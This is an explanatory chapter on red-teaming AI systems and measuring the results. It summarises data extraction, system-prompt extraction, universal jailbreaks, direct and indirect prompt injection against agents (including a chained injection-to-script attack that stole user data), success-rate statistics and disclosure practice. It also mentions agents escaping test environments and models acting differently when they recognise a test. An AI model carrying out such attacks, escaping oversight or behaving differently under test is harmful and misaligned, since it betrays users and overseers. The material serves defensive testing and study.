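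In membership inference, the tester already has a record and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. Models usually make smaller errors on their training examples, so unusually high confidence suggests that the record was among them. Revealing this can itself cause harm. If a hospital trained a model on patients with a rare disease, anyone who could show that a person's record was included would learn that person's diagnosis.

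Vassilev and colleagues report that testers have recovered data such as email addresses from certain models at rates above 8%. Larger models are more likely to repeat their training data exactly, and an attacker who already knows part of a text can usually extract more of it. Researchers recovered fragments of *New York Times* articles by supplying one sentence and letting the model continue.

It is hard to tell from the outside whether a model has revealed real training data. A model can attach a real address to the wrong person, or make up one that looks convincing. Unless the text is public, the tester needs someone with access to the training data to check it, which goes beyond black-box access. Owners can avoid this problem by adding canaries, which are invented records that appear nowhere else, to the data before they train the model. If a tester later gets the model to produce an invented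 customer's telephone number, the number must have come from the training data.

An owner who finds a leak can remove the sensitive records and retrain the model, or retrain it with differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can learn about a single record from the model. Differential privacy usually makes the model less accurate, and it does not stop someone from copying the model, because it protects only the training data.

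Testers can use similar methods to extract an operator's hidden instructions or documents given to the chatbot. In one study that Vassilev and colleagues cite, a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60% of the hidden instructions for some combinations of model and dataset. The shop should therefore not put a password or a secret discount code in its chatbot's instructions.

### Getting past misuse safeguards

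Developers train models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with building weapons, and often add filters. Testers probe these safeguards by asking for forbidden help in many ways and checking whether any of the answers would be useful to someone planning harm. They often focus most on universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of forbidden requests. An attacker who has one doesn't need to find a new method for each request.

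Anthropic tested its safeguard classifiers, separate models that screen users' messages to Claude and its replies, by looking for universal jailbreaks. It offered a bounty to outside testers and opened a demonstration to the public. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the defence, which faced thousands of hours of attacks.

Testers have to judge whether each answer helps, because a model may appear to comply and then write something vague or wrong. Anthropic therefore used a grader that compared each answer with a list of topics a full answer would include, and required it to cover a minimum number of them. The grader also checked whether the answer used technical terms correctly and offered concrete steps, and it could give credit for an incomplete answer that made significant progress. The owner learns much more from this grading than from counting how often the model didn't refuse.

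Several outside groups tested versions of the next system, which Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They included the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI. HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, supported Anthropic's own programme of human testers. Using several groups makes sense, because the ten professionals who tested the university network had few findings in common.

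Safeguards against cyberattacks are especially hard to test because attackers and defenders ask for the same things. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI handles this. Graders rate how harmful the user's request is before they read the answer, because a dangerous answer can make an innocent question look malicious. They then rate how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to supply.

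The two ratings together determine how serious a finding is. If a model writes a working scanner for someone who wants to check their own code, the finding is medium, but it is critical if the user has named a target. Refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure, because most people who ask for this kind of help are developers, students and defenders.

In September 2026, Scale AI sent 1,849 human-written prompts to six models. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Another language model judged each answer and marked it as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The highest violation rate was 44%, from a model with openly available weights. Every closed model from a leading developer stayed under 16%, and the two best models stayed under 1%.

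Every model received the same prompts, so the comparison between models is more informative than the rates themselves. Each prompt was a single message, whereas a real attacker could split a job into harmless-looking pieces or keep trying. Oathout and colleagues advise judging whole conversations and testing models as coding agents that can run the code they write. They have a commercial interest, because Scale AI sells this kind of testing to AI developers.

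### Prompt injection and agents

An agent can take actions as well as write text, so a successful attack on one can have more direct consequences. If the shop's chatbot can issue refunds, testers need to check its refunds as well as its replies.

Researchers who study agents often use "prompt injection" for direct injection too, in which users type instructions that conflict with the operator's. In indirect injection, the kind that worked against Copilot, the user is often the victim.

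*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public contest to attack AI agents. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran it from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute as a sponsor. Almost 2,000 participants competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models in 44 scenarios. They did not know which model they were attacking, and the agents' tools were simulated. In one scenario, participants had to get an AI medical assistant to disclose another patient's records.

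Automated judges assessed each entry, and participants could appeal to experts at the British and American government institutes. Of about 1.8 million attempts, more than 62,000 succeeded, or roughly one in 29. The success rates below are higher because the organisers calculated them per session rather than per attempt.

| What the agent did wrong | Direct injection | Indirect injection |
|---|---|---|
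| Disclosed confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Adopted a conflicting objective | 7.0% | Not reported |
| Produced prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Took a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All categories | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Participants chose what to attack and how, so the contest was not a controlled comparison of direct and indirect injection. Still, the gap for prohibited actions is very large, and these failures matter most for an agent with access to money or records. An operator who tested only what users type would have missed much of the risk.

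The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. One attempt caused violations in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and ten attempts raised this to nearly 100% for most models. High rates are expected because the attacks were chosen for having already worked, but the attacks also worked on two models that had not been in the contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. Attacks that beat the more robust models tended to work on weaker ones too, and models from the same developer often shared weaknesses. A company that uses one model to check another from the same developer may therefore get less protection than it expects.

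More capable models were not reliably more robust. These models are now old, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says developers have made newer ones considerably harder to attack. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), Fredrikson recalls that skilled participants in the company's first contest, in September 2024, could usually jailbreak even the best-defended models within about a day.

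Gray Swan's October 2026 contest covered only indirect injection. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes, and new scenarios appeared each week until 2 November. The best performer on the original platform had been a lawyer from Melbourne, but setting up indirect injections takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, and Fredrikson said fewer people were now able and willing to do it.

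The contest also had safeguards against agents escaping the test, as models had done in several companies' tests that year. A person had to be in charge of each agent, and participants who ignored an agent's misbehaviour could be banned. Gray Swan tried to break out of the simulated environments itself, hired others to do the same, and monitored the agents for signs of escape.

It is unclear how often criminals use prompt injection. In August 2026, OWASP ranked it as the greatest risk to applications built on language models, as it had in both earlier editions of its list. Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reports that it would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that security teams work hard to prevent it, so few successful attacks reach public databases. That may be right, but there could also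 be few recorded incidents because few attackers have tried it so far. The contest results show that the attacks were possible, but they don't measure how common such attacks are.

### Why the whole product needs a test

The same model can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. A model that helps people write stories may also summarise patients' records for a hospital, where a leak would matter far more. Microsoft's AI red team, set up in 2018, had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) review this work in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* and recommend starting from the harm a product could cause and working back to the ways an attacker might cause it.

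Some of the flaws they found had nothing to do with a model. One AI product processed videos using an old version of FFmpeg, a common piece of video software. An attacker could use a specially made video file to exploit a known flaw in that version and potentially gain access to internal resources. A tester who only sent prompts to the model would not have found this flaw. Microsoft fixed it by updating FFmpeg and isolating it from the network.

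In another operation, the attack depended on failures in both the model and the software around it. The testers first used prompt injection to discover the names of the product's internal functions. They then planted instructions that made the model write a script to run those functions. The product executed the script, which extracted users' private data.

Testing the model alone can also exaggerate a risk. An attack that works on the bare model may fail because the product filters the reply, or gain the attacker nothing because the product has no access to anything valuable. Testing the model separately is still useful because the results can inform many products. The shop would learn the most about its chatbot by combining the provider's results for the model with a separate test of the chatbot with its real filters, tools and permissions.

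According to Coker, OWASP considers limiting what a manipulated model can do the most effective defence, and David C of the NCSC also recommends such limits. Whether they hold depends on the software around the model, so checking them also requires a test of the whole product.

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe their own employer's products and give five case studies, so their review can't show how common each kind of flaw is. Its main practical lesson is that simple methods often worked as well as sophisticated ones, and sometimes better, which agrees with the evidence from phishing pages. For example, one model that usually refused harmful requests in text often complied when the testers put the same request in a picture.

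### What scanners automate

Open-source tools automate much of the repetitive work. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) introduces garak, a scanner from the chip maker NVIDIA. The user chooses a model and a probe, such as one for prompt injection, and garak runs the test. Microsoft's PyRIT is more of a toolkit. It can vary a prompt (for instance, by encoding it differently), continue an attack over several messages, and use another model to score the replies. Both tools make it practical to repeat a test on each new version of a model. Like the web scanners that missed half the flaws in WackoPicko, they are best at looking for problems that somebody has already described.

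Automated scoring also has limits. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a language model reliably recognised simple cases such as hate speech but was less reliable in fields like medicine and cybersecurity, where they had to consult specialists. Harm can also depend on language and culture, which a team in one country may not know well enough to judge. In July, *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) introduced Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance, which brings in universities, researchers and regional experts to help find new risks.

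## Counting successes and reading a clean result

An automated tool can send a chatbot thousands of attacks overnight. The chatbot's owner will usually want the outcome as a single number, normally the attack success rate. Testers calculate this rate in at least two ways, which can give very different figures for the same test.

### Attempts and test cases

A test case is one thing the testers try to make the system do. For the shoe shop's chatbot, one test case might be to reveal another customer's order. An attempt is a single try at a test case. The success rate per attempt is the share of attempts that succeed. The success rate per test case is the share of test cases with at least one successful attempt.

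Suppose the shop's testers try 50 test cases 20 times each, and 40 of the 1,000 attempts succeed.

| Where the 40 successes fall | Rate per attempt | Rate per test case |
|---|---|---|
| Two test cases, which succeed every time | 4% | 4% |
| Ten test cases, with four successes each | 4% | 20% |
| 40 test cases, with one success each | 4% | 80% |

In the first row, the shop's developers have two failures that they can reproduce reliably and work on. In the last row, most of the test cases succeed against the chatbot, but only occasionally. An attacker who picks a test case at random has the same chance of success against either chatbot with one try, but a much better chance against the one in the last row with 20 tries.

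A success rate per test case means little without the number of attempts made on each case. *Comparison requires valid measurement* describes how Huang and colleagues compared two ways of jailbreaking Llama 2, an open model from Meta. They reported a success rate of 89% for their own method, after collecting 392 responses to each forbidden request and having a scoring model pick the most promising. They reported 31% for an established method, but collected only one response per request. A request that succeeds only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so these figures can't show which method is better.

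The same paper tests how often repetition alone succeeds. The researchers sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to a smaller version of Llama 2, with no jailbreak, and sampled 50 replies to each at a setting that makes replies very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. In an earlier study by Chu and colleagues, the best of 17 jailbreaking methods reached 88% on that model with about 50 attempts, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but a new jailbreak should at least have to beat plain repetition.

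The attack success rate also depends on the choice of test cases. Some of those 160 requests were harmless, such as a question about how adult websites' paid subscriptions work. Of the ten requests about political activities, the researchers found only one whose answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were fine. A model that answers such questions gets a high attack success rate without doing anything wrong.

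### What repetition adds

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt. It then fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all *k* of them fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 2% and *k* = 100, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one success is about 87%. An attack that looks negligible in a single test is therefore likely to work for someone who can send the shop's chatbot a hundred messages.

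Real test cases differ from one another, so the formula can't simply use their average. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by CAISI (then the US AI Safety Institute), shows how much this matters. The institute tested an agent running on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. It used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces from researchers at ETH Zurich. Each scenario uses an indirect injection to try to divert the agent from a legitimate task to a malicious one.

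The institute looked at five malicious tasks, ranging from emailing a stranger a harmless message to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt per attack and 80% with 25 attempts.

If every attack had succeeded 57% of the time, 25 independent attempts would almost always have produced at least one success, since the chance of 25 failures is 0.43^25, or less than one in a billion. The actual figure was 80% because the attacks were not equally likely to work. Some probably succeeded nearly every time, so repeating them added almost nothing, while others almost never succeeded. For example, if a fifth of the attacks never worked and the rest worked 71% of the time, the average success rate would be 57% for one attempt and 80% for 25. The real mixture was surely more varied, but many of the attacks that failed all 25 times must have had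 a low chance of success, since even an attack that works 10% of the time has only a 7% chance of failing 25 times in a row.

The formula's curve rises steeply when *p* is small and then flattens out, so variation between test cases always makes the real average lower than the formula gives for the average *p*. Testers can also make the opposite mistake and underestimate an effect by looking only at single attempts. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, making Llama 2's replies more random left the success rate for a single attempt at about 20%, except at the most extreme settings. But the rate for 49 attempts rose, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

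A real attacker could succeed more than 80% of the time by rewriting an attack that kept failing, whereas each of the 25 attempts repeated the same one. The average also doesn't show how much harm each task could do. CAISI found that getting the agent to run a malicious script worked often and could make many other attacks possible. Stealing the files worked less often, but one success would be very serious. The shop would learn more from each task's results than from any average.

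The right number of attempts depends on the threat model. If anyone can message the chatbot for free all day, a success rate for 100 attempts is more realistic than a rate for one. The rate for one attempt may be more realistic if the shop blocks an account after its first suspicious message, though the attacker might open other accounts. Allahbakhsh and colleagues want test reports to give the success rate and the conditions under which the attack works, which would let readers judge this themselves.

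### When the judge makes mistakes

Large tests usually rely on another language model to judge which attacks succeeded. The judge can miss real successes and can flag failures as successes. Let *θ* be the true success rate, *c* the share of real successes that the judge catches and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly flags. The judge then reports a success rate of

*r* = *cθ* + *f*(1 − *θ*)

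Solving for the true rate gives

*θ* = (*r* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

Suppose the judge correctly flags 90% of successes, wrongly flags 2% of failures, and flags 5% of all attempts. The true success rate is then (0.05 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or about 3.4%. In 1,000 attempts, about 34 would be real successes, and the judge would flag about 31 of them. It would also flag about 19 of the 966 failures, so about 38% of the successes it reports would be false.

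Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common something is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade other models' answers. They show that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. For the judge in this example, false positives and false negatives cancel out when the true rate is about 17%. At a true rate of 50%, the measured rate would be 46%.

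The correction requires knowing the judge's error rates, so people have to label some of the attempts. This adds uncertainty, which can be large. Suppose the shop's testers make 1,000 attempts and measure the judge's error rates on 100 real successes and 100 real failures. By Lee and colleagues' formula, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate then runs from zero to about 6%. Labeling 1,000 real failures instead of 100 would narrow the interval to 1.7% to 5.4%. When successes are rare, labeling extra failures helps much more than labeling extra successes, because most of the uncertainty comes from the false flags.

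False flags also accumulate when testers repeat attempts. If the judge's mistakes are independent, a test case that never really succeeds has an 87% chance of at least one false flag in 100 attempts, by the same arithmetic as before. A per-test-case success rate based on many attempts can therefore mostly reflect the judge's errors. A person could remove most of these errors by checking at least one flagged reply for each test case.

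Comparisons between models are even easier to get wrong, because a judge may make different mistakes on each. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives an example with two systems against which attacks succeed exactly half the time. The judge correctly classifies 80% of each system's replies, but it misses more successes on one and counts more failed attacks as successes on the other. The reported success rates average 46% and 60%, though the systems are equally safe. Something similar happened in practice in another study, where two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of replying for a harmful one but rarely made this mistake with other models.

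Applying the same correction to both models can make the comparison worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measures a judge's quality as *c* − *f*, the denominator of the fraction above. A judge that guesses at random scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. On a set of biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 when grading one model's answers and only 0.09 when grading another's. Because the correction divides by this score, a score close to zero magnifies any mistake in the error rates. Among these questions, Fiedler found a case where a shared correction confidently favoured the less accurate model.

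Fiedler studied exam answers, but the same arithmetic applies to attacks. The remedy is to measure the judge separately on each model, which requires more labelling. If the judge is barely better than guessing, Fiedler advises treating every estimate with more caution instead of just switching formulas.

### No successes in 300 attempts

Suppose the testers make 300 attempts and none succeeds. The observed success rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. If it is *p*, the chance that *n* random attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find an upper limit, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

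(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

By the rule of three, 300 attempts without a success put the 95% upper limit on the success rate at about 1%. A system with a higher rate would have produced this result less than 5% of the time. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts, and even that limit may be too high for a busy shop. If its testers sampled 3,000 ordinary conversations and found no leaked orders, the result would still be compatible with ten leaks a day among 10,000 daily conversations.

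Drug researchers use the same rule when nobody in a trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends also asking how thorough the methods for detecting the effect were. Security testing needs the same check, because the judge may miss successes. If it catches only half of them, 300 attempts without a flag give an upper limit of 2% on the success rate instead of 1%.

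The rule also works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for patients of different ages and sexes, but each subgroup has fewer trials, so its limit is higher. If the 3,000 attempts are split equally among ten kinds of attack, the limit for each kind is 1%.

The attempts have to be independent random draws from whatever the limit is supposed to describe. Thirty attempts at each of ten test cases add up to 300, but they say little about an eleventh. If each test case either nearly always works or nearly always fails, the testers effectively have a sample of ten, and up to 26% of all such test cases could still succeed. (The exact calculation is needed here, because 3 / *n* is a good approximation only above about 30.)

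The rule fails altogether when an attacker chooses the inputs. It puts an upper limit on the success rate of inputs generated by the testers' method, but an attacker doesn't choose inputs that way. Suppose one odd phrase makes the shop's chatbot approve any refund. Random messages would almost never contain it, so the testers could make millions of attempts without a success and correctly report a tiny success rate, while an attacker who discovers the phrase could use it every time.

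Attackers can also learn from their failures, so defences that pass a fixed set of tests often fail once attackers adapt. The Claude model in the agent-hijacking evaluation resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest known attack worked only 11% of the time. The American institute and its British counterpart then developed new attacks against that model, using some of the tasks in one simulated workplace and holding back others for the test. The strongest new attack succeeded on 81% of the held-back tasks, and the new attacks also worked in the three other simulated workplaces.

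A clean result on a fixed list of attacks is still useful evidence that those attacks no longer work, but it doesn't establish an upper limit on what a determined person could do. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a later contest in which participants hijacked all 13 models at least once.

### Estimating what a fuzzer has not found

Software testers have a more informative way to read a clean result if a machine generates the inputs. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares a fuzzer to an ecologist who catches insects in a rainforest and wants to know how many species are still missing from the sample. In the paper's main example, each input is an insect, and the insect's species is the path the input takes through the program's code and whether it crashes the program.

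The method uses an estimate that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German naval codes in the Second World War. Let *n* be the number of inputs so far and *f*₁ the number of species that have appeared exactly once. The chance that the next input belongs to a new species is then approximately

*f*₁ / *n*

The reason is that an input whose species appears nowhere else in the sample would have counted as a discovery had it come last. This is true of exactly *f*₁ of the *n* inputs. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* explains the intuition that species seen only once are rare, and unseen ones are probably rarer still.

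A new kind of crash would be a new species, so the chance of discovering any new species is an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals a new kind of crash. Unlike the rule of three, this estimate uses information from harmless inputs by counting the paths they take.

Böhme ran AFL, a popular fuzzer, on a widely used program for reading images. It found no crashes, but the estimates changed considerably.

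| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated share of reachable paths found | 78% | 98% |

After 12 hours, the expected wait for a new path was about a minute and a half, so it was worth continuing to fuzz. After 24 hours, the expected wait was 15 minutes. AFL displays the time since the last new path, which is a poor guide because it fluctuates. It showed 18 minutes at the 12-hour point and 31 seconds at the 24-hour point, which would suggest stopping at 12 hours but continuing at 24.

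The last row of the table uses a related formula that also includes the number of paths seen exactly twice. This estimate was less reliable. At 12 hours it gave a total of about 6,400 paths, but after a week the estimated total was only 5,408, of which AFL had found 5,392.

All these estimates cover only inputs that the fuzzer could produce from its starting files and its ways of altering them. They also assume that the chance of finding each species stays fixed. AFL breaks this assumption by building on inputs that reached new code. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) point out in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that the chance of finding a particular error can therefore rise during a run, and they propose estimators that allow for this.

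The original estimate can also be far too high when testers count pieces of code instead of whole paths, because one input may reach hundreds of new pieces. In an example from Lee and Böhme's *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2025), the first input reaches 23 pieces of code, so the estimated "probability" is 23. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached at least one piece of code seen only once, so their estimate can never exceed 1. In tests on eight programs, its typical error was a fifth of the original estimate's. An estimate that is too high is safe but wasteful, because testers keep working after they could reasonably have stopped.

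### The rising cost of each new flaw

The longer a test runs, the more slowly it finds new flaws. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analysed runs on almost 300 open-source programs, totalling more than four years of computing time. Twice as many machines could find the same flaws in half the time, but testers might have to double the number of machines for each additional flaw they wanted to find without running the test longer.

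The difference comes from how rare the remaining flaws are. Suppose three flaws affect one input in 1,000, one in 10,000 and one in 100,000, respectively. Ten times as many machines would find any particular flaw about ten times as fast, but in a fixed time they would typically find only one more flaw, because the next one is ten times as rare.

Böhme and Falk illustrate this with an imaginary case in which Google finds nothing more in a month on 25,000 machines. It then uses 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five critical flaws and fixes them. An attacker with 5 million machines and the same fuzzer would have at most about a 15% chance of finding another critical flaw in a month. Defenders can therefore make further discoveries very expensive by testing heavily first.

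The researchers estimated results for millions of machines by dividing the times from ordinary runs, as if each machine had worked faster, and ignored the overhead of coordinating many machines. They say this makes their cost estimates optimistic. A more important limit is the assumption that the attacker uses the same fuzzer as the defender. Someone with a different method might quickly find a flaw that the defender's fuzzer could never reach, just as code review and scanning found very different flaws in the same websites.

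### What carries over to models

The species method doesn't depend on a programming language or a particular way of generating tests, according to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018). So in principle, the shop's testers could use it on a chatbot. Suppose a program generates 2,000 random attacks and the testers sort the successful ones into 12 kinds of failure, six of which occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next attack reveals a new kind is 6 / 2,000, or 0.3%. If all 12 kinds had occurred many times, the testers would have more reason to think that this generator would reveal few new ones.

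It is hard to decide what counts as a species. A fuzzer like AFL gets the path from instrumentation inside the program, but a black-box tester of a chatbot sees only the replies. One person might sort those replies into five kinds of failure and another into fifty, and their estimates would differ. A test with no failures is even harder to interpret. If the testers classify only failures, *f*₁ is zero and so is the estimate, which is too optimistic. They would also have to classify the harmless replies, using categories related to how close the chatbot came to failing.

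Random generation is also a smaller part of testing models than of testing software. Human testers and attacking models change their approach after each reply, so their attempts are neither independent nor drawn from a fixed collection. The numbers apply to real use only if the model behaves there as it does under test, which it may not do if it can recognise a test.

The lesson about effort carries over more easily, at least as a warning. Rerunning known attacks on each new version of a chatbot takes little work, and the results may improve quickly as the developer fixes the flaws those attacks expose. Finding a new kind of attack is likely to take much more work. If the shop's testers find fewer flaws each week, they may have already found most of what their own approach can find. Another tester with different ideas, or a newer model, could start finding flaws again at once.

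## Reporting, fixing and disclosing what was found

A security test makes a system safer only if someone fixes the weaknesses it finds, so the report has to convince the owner that each weakness is real and give the developers enough detail to remove it. Scarfone and colleagues suggest writing separate versions for different readers. The shoe shop's managers want to know what an attacker could do, while its programmers want to know where the mistake is.

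Two findings from an imaginary test of the shop show what a good report contains.

| Part of the finding | Order pages on the website | Customer-service chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Any customer with an account | Model version and settings, filters on, hidden instructions on a copy of a supplier's page |
| Evidence | The altered web address and the dummy order it opened | Transcripts of 50 runs with the hidden text, 18 of which revealed a dummy order, and 50 without it, none of which did |
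| Impact | A customer can read everyone's orders | A stranger can read any order the chatbot can search |
| Severity | A standard score | A score that takes the chatbot's permissions into account |
| Root cause | The page checks that visitors are logged in, but not whose order they open | The model follows instructions in what it reads, and it can search every order |
| Remedy | Check the order's owner on every request | Let the chatbot search only the current customer's orders |
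| Retest | Repeat the request, then vary it | Repeat all the runs, then try new wordings |

The root cause of a vulnerability is often how an organisation works. If a server lacks a patch because nobody is responsible for updates, installing the patch fixes only that server. Scarfone and colleagues therefore want recommendations to cover procedures as well as technical repairs. An action plan then sets out the tasks, resources and dates.

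The organisation should try each repair on a copy of the system first, because a patch can break something else. Afterwards, the testers repeat the original test exactly to check whether the repair worked. It makes sense to try variations too, because a hurried programmer may have blocked only the request in the report. Some organisations just ask the responsible staff to sign a list of completed repairs, which costs less but doesn't show that the weakness has gone.

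### Names, classes and scores

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (CVE) gives each known vulnerability a standard name, so that people know they are discussing the same flaw. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of mistake. The flaw in the order pages belongs to CWE-639, in which users reach someone else's record by changing the value that identifies it. The flaw would normally get its own CVE entry if it were in software that thousands of shops use, but not if it were only in this shop's website.

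The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, the scorer chooses a level for each characteristic of the flaw, and the standard assigns a number to each level. For the order pages, the calculation has two parts:

- Ease of exploitation: 8.22 × 0.85 (works over the internet) × 0.77 (simple attack) × 0.62 (needs an ordinary account) × 0.85 (needs no help from a victim) ≈ 2.84
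- Impact: 6.42 × 0.56 (serious loss of confidentiality and no other damage) ≈ 3.60

The total is about 6.43, which the standard rounds up to 6.5, or "medium". If the attack needed no account, 0.85 would replace 0.62 and the score would be 7.5, or "high".

Version 4.0 replaces this formula with a table of scores based on expert comparisons. It scores the original flaw 7.1 ("high"), so a report should always state which version it uses. In both versions, the base score describes the flaw in general and doesn't account for the owner's threat model.

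### Telling the maker first

Suppose the testers trace the flaw to shopping software that the shop bought. Other shops that use it are at risk too, and only the software's maker can fix it for everyone. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder tells the maker privately and publishes after an agreed time. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has long used a 90-day deadline, and the CERT Coordination Center has long used 45 days. The deadline gives the maker time to prepare a fix and a reason not to ignore the report.

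Bug bounties pay outsiders for valid reports. In the Cyber Resilience Act, the European Union justifies them on the grounds that information about flaws in popular products can fetch high prices on the black market. The company decides which flaws qualify, and that decision is harder for AI. When OpenAI opened its bounty programme in April 2023, it excluded jailbreaks because they weren't separate bugs that someone could fix directly.

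Some AI companies have offered bounties for flaws in their models, with narrow definitions of what qualifies. Anthropic's bounty was for universal jailbreaks, and in 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single jailbreak that defeated its safeguards on a whole set of biology and chemistry questions. Narrow definitions make claims easier to judge, but a researcher who finds a different kind of harmful behaviour may have nowhere to claim a reward.

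### Reproducing a flaw that comes and goes

A programmer can usually reproduce a software flaw by following the steps in the report. A report of a chatbot flaw needs a success rate and the settings used. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) advises investigators with black-box access to keep transcripts, times and the interface version. Even with these records, outsiders have no established way to verify which version of the model answered them.

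The shop can preserve more evidence than its testers can. It should copy its logs, the chatbot's instructions and the documents the chatbot retrieved as soon as it receives the finding, because all of these may change within days.

Retesting also takes more work when the flaw is rare. Suppose an attack worked once in 50 runs before the repair and never in 50 runs afterwards. If its true success rate was 2% and the repair did nothing, the chance of 50 failures would still be 0.98^50, or about 36%. By the rule of three, testers would need about 150 runs without a success to be reasonably confident that the rate had fallen below 2%. For the finding in the table, 50 runs without a success would be good evidence of improvement, because that attack had worked in 36% of runs.

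### Scoring the application around the model

Since a flaw's severity depends on the product around the model, OWASP is developing a score for AI agents, the AIVSS, that takes an agent's capabilities into account. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to 19 March. It starts from the flaw's CVSS 4.0 score, *B*, and adds an amount for the agent's capabilities:

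uplift = (10 − *B*) × (*F* / 10) × *T*

score = (*B* + uplift) × *M*

*F* is the sum of ten scores, each 0, 0.5 or 1, for factors such as how freely the agent acts and which tools it controls. *T* is 1 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if someone has published a working demonstration or a detailed description, and 0.5 if no exploit is known. *M* is 1 with weak or no protection, 0.83 with partial protection and 0.67 with strong protection.

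Suppose the shop's chatbot has a flaw with a CVSS score of 7.1. The chatbot gets 1 for issuing refunds without approval and 1 for letting ordinary language direct its tools. It gets 0.5 for each of five factors present to a limited degree, such as its memory, and 0 for the other three, so *F* is 4.5. With a published demonstration, the uplift is 2.9 × 0.45 × 0.97, or about 1.3. The score is 8.4 without protection and 5.6 with strong protection.

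In OWASP's example, a flaw with a CVSS score of 2.1 gets an AIVSS score of 7.1 because of the agent around it. OWASP recommends restricting the agent, since patching the flaw alone would not reduce the risk much.

The scoring formula is less convincing than the principle behind it. OWASP calls the CVSS score a floor, yet strong protection took the shop's score well below it. The formula also omits how often an attack succeeds, which is one of the main things a tester measures. OWASP says the minimum value of *M* is provisional and advises against averaging scores or ranking findings by small differences. For now, the list of ten factors is probably more useful to the shop than the final score, because it shows which permissions to reduce.

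### One class, many instances

In 2025, Microsoft assigned CVE-2025-32711 to a Copilot flaw that Aim Security had found, and fixed the flaw on its own servers. The fix blocked one route for stealing data, but Copilot still had to read text from strangers. Retraining a model can be similarly limited, because the model may learn to refuse the examples in a report but still comply when they are reworded.

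Sinha and colleagues recommend treating an unpatchable AI flaw as a class, like a CWE entry, and each way of exploiting it as a separate vulnerability, like a CVE entry. Indirect prompt injection would be a class, and an attack that used it against Copilot would be one instance. A developer could then close the report on an instance without suggesting that it had solved the general problem. The report on the class would stay open, with advice on limiting the damage.

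They also expect disclosure to take longer and involve more people, especially for models with openly available weights. A company can change a model on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that others have downloaded. According to Woolslayer (2026), in *Europe's New AI Security Standard*, a European standard for AI security takes a similar approach, requiring a public disclosure policy and calling for developers to plan for models that are hard to update. Woolslayer works for HackerOne, which sells disclosure programmes.

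A single attack may also work on several companies' models. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues used open models to find strings of text that overcame safeguards, and some also worked on chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A tester who finds such an attack through the shop's chatbot may have to contact half a dozen developers, each with its own reporting form and rules.

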